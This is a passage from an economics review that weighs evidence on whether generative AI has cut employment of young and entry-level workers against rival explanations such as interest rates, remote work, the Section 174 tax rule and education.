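Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators," not causal estimates. They have also become more careful. In the conclusion of the November 2025 version, they called the results consistent with the hypothesis that generative AI had begun to affect entry-level employment "significantly." They kept the sentence in the August 2026 version but removed that word. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they acknowledge legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused and how far it extends beyond ADP's clients.

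The researchers using ADP's data still think AI is probably part of the explanation, mainly because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. They can't check whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring juniors, because ADP removes the firms' identities from the data. The nearest substitute is a comparison of states. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States with heavy AI use may also have more technology companies and more remote work, so the comparison is suggestive at best without data on individual employers.

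## Whether employers that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers

Studies comparing employers by their AI use have produced mixed results on whether adoption reduces junior hiring. At US firms that recruited people to build generative AI into their work, junior employment fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms. But a study of firms' AI spending found that the heaviest spenders added entry-level workers. In Denmark, young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI declined as it did in the United States, but employers that had adopted AI chatbots did not account for the decline.

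### Why adoption matters

Cook said that some employers were using AI for tasks that entry-level workers used to do, which would be true even if only a handful of companies did so. This could help explain graduates' unemployment only if those employers also need fewer entry-level workers and there are enough such employers to affect the job market.

Exposure scores can't establish either point because they are assigned to occupations, not employers. A junior accountant gets the same score at a firm that bans chatbots as at one that has automated its bookkeeping. If both firms stop hiring junior accountants, the cause is probably something they share, such as high interest rates, but if only the automated firm stops, AI is a more likely cause.

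That comparison requires knowing which employers have adopted AI, and survey estimates of adoption vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census Bureau survey and found that 18 percent of US firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, had AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Atlanta Fed researchers (2026) surveyed executives and put the share of US firms using AI at 78 percent. Question wording explains some of the variation. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the adoption rate jumped when it began asking about any business function.

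### Junior jobs at American adopters

The most detailed American comparison is *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025). It uses LinkedIn profiles and job ads collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The May 2026 version covers 281,111 US firms and about 66 million workers from 2015 to early 2025.

Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has posted at least one ad for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to bring generative AI into the firm's own work. They searched 199 million ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and had a language model separate real integrator jobs from passing mentions. They found 10,433 adopters, which make up 3.7 percent of the firms but employ 16 percent of the workers.

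Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at non-adopters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing, with no break in its trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same result when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both groups equally.

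At employers that adopted AI, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as it did in the ADP payroll records. Junior workers at these employers also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether tasks had disappeared from junior jobs, which is close to Cook's wording. They matched 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms to the tasks in O*NET. After ChatGPT's release, tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in junior ads at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Senior ads showed no such change. The estimate for juniors is only marginally significant, and a task's disappearance from ads doesn't establish that AI now does it. But this result is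 more direct evidence for Cook's remark than a fall in headcount.

In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) attribute 52 percent of the decline in job ads' AI exposure to employers recruiting for different jobs and 39.5 percent to employers redesigning the same jobs. Junior jobs changed in both ways, while senior jobs changed mainly through a shift in hiring.

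The timing of the decline weakens the case that AI adoption caused it. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator ad, so roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Yet junior employment across the whole group began to fall in early 2023, before most of these firms had posted such an ad.

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also tracked each firm from the date of its first ad. Junior employment began to decline about two quarters later and was down 8 percent after eight quarters, with no decline beforehand. This is better evidence that adoption affects junior employment. However, the data end in early 2025, so only the small minority of adopters that had adopted by early 2023 can be followed for eight quarters.

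### How comparing two firms can mislead

In their 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink's working paper *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026). The two groups may already differ, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may respond to AI before they adopt it, and the effects of adoption may spread to other employers.

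To illustrate these problems with an invented example, two firms each start with 100 junior workers, and one adopts AI. The table shows how many juniors each firm has afterwards, the gap a researcher would find, and how many junior jobs AI actually removed across both firms.

| What happened | Adopter | Non-adopter | Gap found | Junior jobs lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slump in the adopter's industry cost it 8 juniors | 90 | 100 | −10 | 2 |
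| The non-adopter's staff used AI without the researcher knowing | 90 | 95 | −5 | 15 |
| The adopter cut 10 juniors before adopting, expecting AI to replace them | 90 | 100 | 0, counted from adoption | 10 |
| The non-adopter hired the 10 people the adopter turned away | 90 | 110 | −20 | 0 |

The same gap can therefore be far too large or far too small. All four problems could affect the American result.

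Adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data look very different from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at non-adopters. About 47 percent of their juniors work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22 percent at non-adopters. More than half of the adopters are in the information industry or professional services. In Denmark, *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger firms were more likely to adopt, as were firms with better digital infrastructure.

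Hosseini and Lichtinger try to remove these differences. They allow juniors and seniors in each broad industry to follow separate trends, and they find no sign that juniors at adopters react more strongly to interest-rate surprises. These tests make a pure interest-rate explanation less likely. But the industry groups are very broad. "Information" includes both software publishers and newspapers, and "professional services" includes both computer consultants and law firms, so the controls might not remove the effect of a slump specific to tech.

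Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI. Juniors make up about half of adopters' new hires but only 41 percent of their staff. If such a firm stops hiring for any reason, its junior workforce will tend to shrink faster than its senior workforce, because juniors who leave or are promoted aren't replaced.

Poor measurement probably pushes the estimate in the other direction. A firm whose employees all use ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for an AI integrator. If AI reduced junior hiring there too, the comparison would understate the effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked their measure against LinkedIn job descriptions and found that mentions of generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms. Adopters seem to use it more, but other firms use it too.

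Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the early decline in junior hiring to employers anticipating AI's effects, an explanation Crane and Soto couldn't rule out for coders. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, so managers had noticed it. Cutting junior hiring in advance would still be an effect of AI, but it differs from what Cook described because AI would not yet be doing the work.

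A 9 percent gap between adopters and other firms can't be converted into a national number, because one firm's adoption of AI can affect employment at others. Juniors whom adopters turned away may have found work elsewhere, which would widen the gap without reducing total employment. Competition can also hide job losses. If AI lets an adopter cut prices and take customers from a rival, the adopter may hire while the rival shrinks. Adoption would then appear to raise employment even if the two firms together employ fewer people.

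### Job ads and AI spending

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note by two Federal Reserve Board economists, tests whether AI adoption reduces job ads of all kinds. It was published on March 27, a month after Cook's speech, and covers September 2023 to November 2025. The note measures adoption in each industry by the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI or planned to, and at each firm by the share of its earlier job ads that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. It then compares adoption with the number of new ads 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later.

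Neither measure showed a reduction. Across 72 industries, most estimates were slightly positive and only one of eight was statistically significant. Across about a million firms, a higher share of AI ads went with more ads a month later, and this relationship faded to zero after 12 months. Even at its strongest it was tiny. The coefficient was 0.082 and AI ads made up 1.6 percent of the average firm's ads, so the implied increase is

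$$0.082 \times 0.016 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 percent. Liu and Webber don't claim that adoption caused it. A firm that is expanding may simply advertise for AI specialists and everyone else at about the same time.

This result is compatible with a fall in junior hiring, because Liu and Webber counted all ads together. Juniors make up 41 percent of staff at the average adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. A 9 percent fall in junior staff would reduce total employment by 3.7 percent, which a 6 percent rise in senior staff would offset. Liu and Webber point out that other hiring may offset losses in some occupations. Their note is good evidence that adopters weren't cutting back overall by late 2025, but it provides little evidence about junior workers.

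*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) conflicts directly with Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. It measures adoption by how much firms paid for AI, using card and bill payments that the financial technology company Ramp handled for 21,559 US firms. At the firms that spent the most on AI, employment grew by roughly 10 percent after adoption and entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent. Firms that spent little showed no significant change. According to Ellison (2026), the heavy spenders paid about $30 or more per employee per month.

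Both studies take their employment figures from Revelio, so differences in workforce data are unlikely to explain why one found a 9 percent fall in junior employment and the other a 12 percent rise. The definition of adoption and the choice of firms are more likely reasons. The study that found a rise measured adoption by spending on AI, which is a better measure of use than job ads, but a fast-growing company has both the money to buy AI and a need for new staff. Two of the study's three authors work at Ramp, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the sample covers only firms that use Ramp's services. The result is a counterexample to the idea that adoption always shrinks junior employment, but it doesn't establish that AI created those jobs.

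Firms can also replace freelancers with AI, which a count of employees would miss. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that firms were shifting spending from online labor marketplaces to AI.

### Why Denmark looks different

Denmark has better data on adoption than the United States because its statistics agency can link survey answers to official job records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The late-2024 survey has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Workers reported whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged their use, provided its own chatbot or offered training. Humlum and Vestergaard compared adopters and non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release, using monthly records of pay,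 hours and jobs up to December 2024.

For workers who used chatbots, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in employment, hiring or departures, including among workers early in their careers. The same was true of workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training.

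Chatbots did change how people worked. At workplaces with all three kinds of support, 28 percent of workers used chatbots daily and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85 percent of users spent the saved time on other tasks, which may be why employers didn't need fewer people.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers fell in exposed Danish occupations, much as it did in the United States, but the decline was no larger at employers that had adopted chatbots. It should have been larger there if AI were replacing young workers mainly where employers had introduced it. This finding is the most important for Cook's remark and the best evidence against using the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs to measure what AI does inside firms.

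| Study | Country and data | What counts as adoption | Result for junior or early-career workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, LinkedIn profiles and job ads | An ad for a generative AI integrator | About 9% fewer juniors relative to non-adopters |
| Liu and Webber | US, job ads and Census survey | Industry use of AI, or earlier ads asking for AI skills | Not measured; no fall in total ads |
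| Kharazian and colleagues | US, payments and Revelio records | Spending on AI | 12% more entry-level staff at heavy spenders |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, surveys and official records | Employer encourages chatbots | No difference from non-adopters |

The Danish and American results probably differ for several reasons, an obvious one being how deeply employers adopted AI. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot costs little, and most employers in exposed Danish occupations had done so in some form. Fewer firms recruit a specialist to rebuild their work around AI, and doing so is more likely to change whom they hire.

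Workers at Danish non-adopters also used AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them at work, which would shrink any measured effect. But only 7 percent used them daily, compared with 28 percent at the most supportive workplaces. If the effect on hiring were proportional to daily use, the comparison would still capture three quarters of it, so a large effect should have been visible.

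Timing explains little of the difference between the Danish and American results, because the Danish records run through December 2024 and the American decline had already reached 9 percent by the middle of that year. Stricter employment law isn't an obvious explanation either, since Humlum and Vestergaard describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to American ones. In Sweden, where recent hires are normally the first to be laid off, employers with jobs highly exposed to AI also cut back on hiring 22- to 25-year-olds, according to ProMarket. But the Swedish study measures exposure, so it can't show whether adoption was the cause.

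The American figure may also reflect the kind of firm that adopts AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within the same exposed occupations, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are concentrated in sectors that had just been through a hiring boom and bust. If that slump accounts for part of the American gap, one would expect a smaller effect in Denmark. Applying the Danish method to American firms would help settle the question, but US researchers don't yet have the linked data it requires.

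### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies that announce layoffs increasingly cite AI. They attributed 87,714 job cuts to it between January and May 2026, or 22 percent of all cuts announced in those months, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Ellison reports. The count relies on employers' own explanations, and they have reasons to cite AI. Investors expect companies to use it, and Brookings points out that a chief executive can more proudly attribute layoffs to AI than to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

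California's unemployment insurance records provide a partial check. Claimants state their previous occupation, so Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) were able to sort claims by AI exposure in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. The most exposed group filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but they found no statistically significant increase in exposed workers' share from before the pandemic.

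College-educated workers in highly exposed occupations did file more claims after ChatGPT's release, while the trend for those in less exposed occupations didn't noticeably change. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in the technology sectors. Hyman and colleagues think this may be an early sign of disruption by AI, but the pattern also fits the end of the tech industry's pandemic hiring boom. The records can't separate these explanations because they show whether workers were exposed to AI, not whether their employers adopted it. The records also leave out graduates looking for a first job.

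Hyman and colleagues then examined six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. TechInformed reports that benefit claims rose after the layoff dates the companies had filed with the authorities, and that about 58 percent of the affected workers claimed benefits within 10 weeks. The layoffs were therefore real, which meets Cook's standard that announcements must show up in the data. But the claims don't show whether AI caused the layoffs, because they would also have risen if the companies had cut staff for another reason and blamed AI.

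Predictions of layoffs have been less accurate. Young workers' separation rates in the ADP records have fallen since 2022, even in exposed occupations, although 78 percent of 804 US hiring managers in an April 2024 survey cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger expected AI to lead to layoffs of recent graduates. These figures don't show what share of AI layoff announcements are true, and such announcements don't cover companies that quietly stop recruiting juniors.

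### What employers report and expect

Large surveys, in which employers have less reason to impress investors, suggest much smaller effects than the announcements do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau survey, Bonney and colleagues found that reductions in employment were rare, at about 2 percent, although firms that used AI more deeply were more likely to report them.

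Around November 2025, American executives predicted that AI would lower their headcount by 1.2 percent over the next three years, or about 0.4 percent a year, according to the Atlanta Fed. A survey of 734 executives in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also points to a small overall decline. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs and smaller ones to add technical jobs. In the New York Fed's 2025 regional surveys (summarized by Liu and Webber), very few firms had laid anyone off because of AI, but more expected to do so or to scale back hiring.

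These answers are hard to reconcile with large job losses from AI by early 2026. But they don't rule out a sharp fall in junior hiring, because the main questions concern total headcount, and young workers are a small part of it. A firm with the same age mix as the ADP sample could cut its 22- to 25-year-olds by a tenth and lose only 0.7 percent of its staff, which an executive might reasonably report as no effect.

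## Explanations other than AI

Job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI is unlikely to have started the decline. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in tech explain that early phase better. They are much weaker explanations for why the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs was still widening in 2026. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Accounting for it halves the gap, but education could be either a separate cause or the means by which AI contributes to the gap.

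### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that this tightening, not AI, was probably the main cause of the decline in entry-level jobs. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios reported their argument in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* in January 2026, the month before Cook's statement.

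Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to finance growth, and companies stop recruiting when they stop growing. This could look like an effect of AI only if the jobs most exposed to AI are concentrated in sectors that react strongly to rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed quintile.

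Their main evidence is the timing of the declines in job ads and employment. They sorted 238 million US job ads from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast, using the same exposure scores as the ADP study. Ads in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Almost half of the decline in employment among young developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy assurances for companies, that August.

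Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* on February 9, two weeks before Cook's speech. They used published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had reacted to past changes in interest rates. On average, jobs more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs also did worse than average whether or not their occupations were sensitive to rates.

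In the August 2026 version of the ADP study, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, before any controls are added. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, the gap is 17.8 points.

That result is less decisive than it looks because the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how interest rates affect goods production. They may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms and consultancies, and they don't distinguish young workers from older ones. The Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* tested industries instead and also found that those exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to rates. It still attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025 to monetary policy, but not the abrupt drop in hiring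 after ChatGPT's release.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the interest-rate explanation. It uses monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in AI-exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than others. Their advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters of 2023–2025 it disappeared. In a simple regression, exposed groups' risk rises sharply after ChatGPT's release. But when the regression allows the effect of interest rates to vary with exposure, the rise is no longer significant.

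This regression can't separate the two causes cleanly, because rates were low in nearly every month of the data before ChatGPT's release and high in every month after it. Exposed workers' risk stopped rising after the release, when AI was spreading. This finding is more useful and counts against AI as a cause of layoffs, but these records would hardly show a fall in hiring.

### The end of the tech hiring boom

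Tech companies hired heavily during the pandemic. If they then stopped recruiting because they had overhired, the decline in employment should be concentrated in tech firms and computer occupations and should end once staffing is back to normal.

The ADP records don't fit the first prediction. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs is essentially unchanged. It is only slightly smaller when they leave out the information industry and computer systems design firms. A tech slump also can't explain why young customer service representatives lost ground.

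These tests exclude coders, so they can't explain what happened to them. The boom and bust matters more for coders. Controlling for industry, Crane and Soto attribute a good part of the slowdown in coder-intensive industries to a slump in those industries. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's release in only a few states, including California and Washington. Those two states are home to the largest tech companies, which had both overhired and adopted AI early, so geography doesn't settle whether the bust or AI was responsible either.

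### The tax rule on research costs

Until 2022, American companies could deduct their research costs, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid them. Section 174 of the tax code, as amended by the 2017 tax law, then required them to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad.

A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries would have no profit, and under the old rule it would have owed no tax. Under the amended rule it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, because the five-year schedule started at midyear, so it would owe 21 percent of $900,000, or $189,000. It would get the remaining deductions later. If it kept spending the same amount, it could deduct the equivalent of 30 percent of a year's salaries in the second year, 50 percent in the third and the full amount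 by the sixth. The change therefore mainly reduced companies' cash, and the effect was largest in 2022.

If this explanation is right, demand for software workers of all ages should have weakened from 2022 and recovered after July 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research. The start of the decline fits, but the recovery fits less well. Ads for software jobs were already rising from late February 2025, although some companies may have anticipated the new law. The gap for young workers in the ADP records kept widening for a year after Congress acted.

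Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that their results excluding tech firms and coders also count against the tax explanation. For coders themselves, the best evidence is Crane and Soto's finding that growth also slowed outside the coder-intensive industries. But neither study compares companies that faced large tax bills with companies that didn't, so the size of the tax effect on coders is unknown.

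### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train and supervise from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, formalize this by calculating what a junior is worth to an employer:

$$V_J = \frac{m + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}.$$

Here $m$ is a junior's annual output minus wages and the cost of seniors' supervision time, $\lambda$ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, and $V_S$ is the value of a senior. $r$ is the discount rate, and $\delta$ is the rate at which juniors leave. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, juniors' share of new hires is $V_J/(V_J + V_S)$.

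In an invented example, a senior is worth $100,000, $m$ is $5,000, and $r$ and $\delta$ add up to 0.2. If a quarter of juniors become seniors each year, a junior is worth about $67,000 and juniors make up 40 percent of hires. If remote work slows learning so that only 15 percent become seniors each year, a junior is worth about $57,000 and the junior share of hires falls to 36 percent. More time spent on supervision would reduce that share further.

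Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can help with. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, so a study that measures only one may be detecting the other's effect. Lambert and Schindler tested both together on 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The table shows how much juniors' share of new hires fell between the years before the pandemic and 2023–2025 for each standard deviation of exposure.

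| Fall in juniors' share of new hires, points | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, by state and occupation | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| AI, by state and occupation | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Remote work, by firm and occupation | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| AI, by firm and occupation | 1.59 | 0.45 |

Most of the apparent effect of AI disappears, while most of the effect of remote work remains. Lambert and Schindler also found a larger effect for remote work than for AI when they dropped computer occupations, and simulations suggest that ordinary noise in the AI scores is unlikely to explain the difference. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 also shifted toward experienced workers afterwards, by roughly 1 to 1.3 points relative to similar firms. But Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI, and they don't rule out large effects of AI on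 other outcomes.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), by Emanuel of the New York Fed and two coauthors, reports that young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point in occupations suited to remote work, while older workers' unemployment in those occupations fell slightly. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates soon returned to its earlier level. The researchers estimate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024.

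The mechanism has good support from one large company. Its workers received more feedback when they sat near colleagues, and it hired fewer beginners while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except for teams spread across several locations. But the 64 percent is a share of a rise of only about 0.6 points among graduates under 29, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. The New York Fed's main series for recent graduates rose by two points.

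The ADP records conflict with Lambert and Schindler's result. Using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. The most likely reasons for the conflict are that Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and define juniors by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define them by age.

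The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. Economist David Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate, digitally recorded tasks that AI could then take over (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Forked Lightning newsletter). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which firms that had adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If remote work did make AI easier to adopt, a study that controls for remote work also removes some of the effect of AI.

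Offshoring has a similar mechanism, since people can often do remote work from another country. It too predicts losses mainly in jobs suited to remote work, so the decline among tellers and receptionists counts against it as a full explanation. Section 174 also made foreign research less attractive. But none of these studies tracks whether employers filled the missing junior jobs abroad, so offshoring remains mostly untested.

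### A general slowdown in hiring

When employers hire little and lay off few people, newcomers are hurt most. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens report that job openings have fallen since April 2023 while layoffs have stayed low. Most workers therefore kept their jobs, but people looking for a first job had fewer openings to apply for.

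Such a slowdown can seem to single out young workers even when it doesn't, because workers keep turning 26 and leaving the 22–25 group. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age, where employers freeze hiring for a year but lay no one off. The 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, while every other group stays the same size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that firms cut hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs below the rate needed to replenish the group, but didn't do so for other groups.

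Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that ads for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as one would expect in a general slowdown. Lambert and Schindler, who also used Lightcast data, found that ads asking for no more than three years of experience declined relative to other ads in exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler's data cover four countries, and the findings may conflict because the two pairs of researchers define junior jobs differently.

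Rodgers and Kassens measured the slowdown's contribution in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). They related individual outcomes in the CPS to five conditions that vary by state and month, then calculated how much each contributed between April 2023 and December 2025. The table gives their results for recent college graduates, with a total that is the simple sum of the five contributions.

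| Factor | Unemployment rate, points | Share employed, points |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 | −2.64 |
| More openings that require AI skills | +1.68 | −0.79 |
| Shrinking manufacturing | −1.60 | +2.22 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 | +0.14 |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| All five factors | +2.18 | −1.06 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | −3.23 |

Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle is still the main factor. But AI-related openings contribute about three quarters as much to graduates' unemployment as the decline in all openings does. Their measure counts ads that ask for skills such as machine learning, so it reflects employers raising their requirements, whereas Cook described AI doing the work of junior employees. If AI also led employers to post fewer jobs, part of its effect would be counted in the decline in all openings.

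The breakdown is questionable. It attributes a 1.6-point reduction in graduates' unemployment rate to the shrinking of the manufacturing sector, which is hard to explain, and the model may not reliably separate trends that moved together. The five factors also explain only a third of the fall in the share of graduates with jobs.

A general slowdown should have hurt all new entrants. In December 2025, the St. Louis Fed's *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* reported that young adults out of school and without a degree were suffering most. In the later study, however, unemployment rose by two points among recent graduates but only 0.2 points among new entrants with no more than a high school diploma. Among Black new entrants with the same schooling, it rose by almost 13 points. Fewer openings explain much of why first jobs became harder to find, but not why graduates lost ground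 to other new entrants.

### Education as a cause or a channel

Educated workers may be doing worse for reasons unrelated to AI. The pandemic disrupted schools and colleges, so recent graduates may have learned less than earlier ones. Demand for graduates also stopped growing faster than demand for other workers around 2000. Either explanation predicts declines in all jobs that usually require a degree, whether or not AI can do them.

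Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The table shows how much young workers' employment fell in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed. It gives separate results for firms with records since 2018, the sample they prefer for this test, and for the larger group with records since 2021.

| Characteristics held constant | Firms since 2018, points | Firms since 2021, points |
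|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job ads | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 (weakly significant) | 5.9 (not significant) |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work in ads | 8.0 (not significant) | 5.1 (not significant) |

Education is the only control that makes a large difference. With interest rates and remote work added, the gap is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the estimate is compatible with either no effect or the full 17.9 points.

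This result could have two explanations. Employers may have become less willing to hire graduates because the pandemic damaged their education. Exposed jobs would then decline because they employ many graduates, and controlling for degrees would correctly remove a decline wrongly attributed to AI. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work that degrees prepare people for, such as drafting, calculating and looking up rules. A job's share of graduates would then be another measure of how much of it AI can do, and controlling for degrees would remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

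The data contain few jobs that could help distinguish the effect of AI from a separate problem with graduate work. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so that group has no graduate jobs to compare with accountants or developers. The limited evidence is mixed. Graduate occupations declined regardless of exposure, which favors a separate problem with graduate work. But there is also a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs among occupations with few graduates, which favors AI.

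Frank and colleagues report a result that fits poorly with the idea that AI has devalued what graduates know. They matched graduates to millions of course syllabi and found that those who had studied more material exposed to language models got jobs faster after ChatGPT's release. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also had higher starting pay. But the syllabi end in 2017, the salaries are estimates, and the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years.

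### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs before and after November 2022 isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and they weren't doing so beforehand. In the ADP records, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit in-person work hardest. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since lost about 17 points more.

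The earlier decline was at least as fast as the later one. It totaled thirteen points in a little over two years, a pace that would have produced a further fall of about 20 points by June 2026. By this crude standard, the trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared months before ChatGPT's release.

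Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if exposed jobs were only giving up a pandemic gain, the earlier decline should have stopped once they returned to their old position, which happened by late 2022. It continued for more than three years, long after interest rates had peaked and even as they fell. Iscenko and Curto Millet critiqued the August 2025 version of the study, so they did not have to account for the latest widening.

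This is a good reply to explanations based on interest rates or a temporary hiring boom, although hiring can take time to recover after rates fall. It is a weaker reply to explanations based on slow, lasting changes, because remote work has stayed common and students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted are still graduating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this and name both as plausible contributors alongside AI. Their best evidence for AI in particular remains the link with automated use, which none of the other explanations obviously predicts.

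### How far the rivals explain coders and graduates

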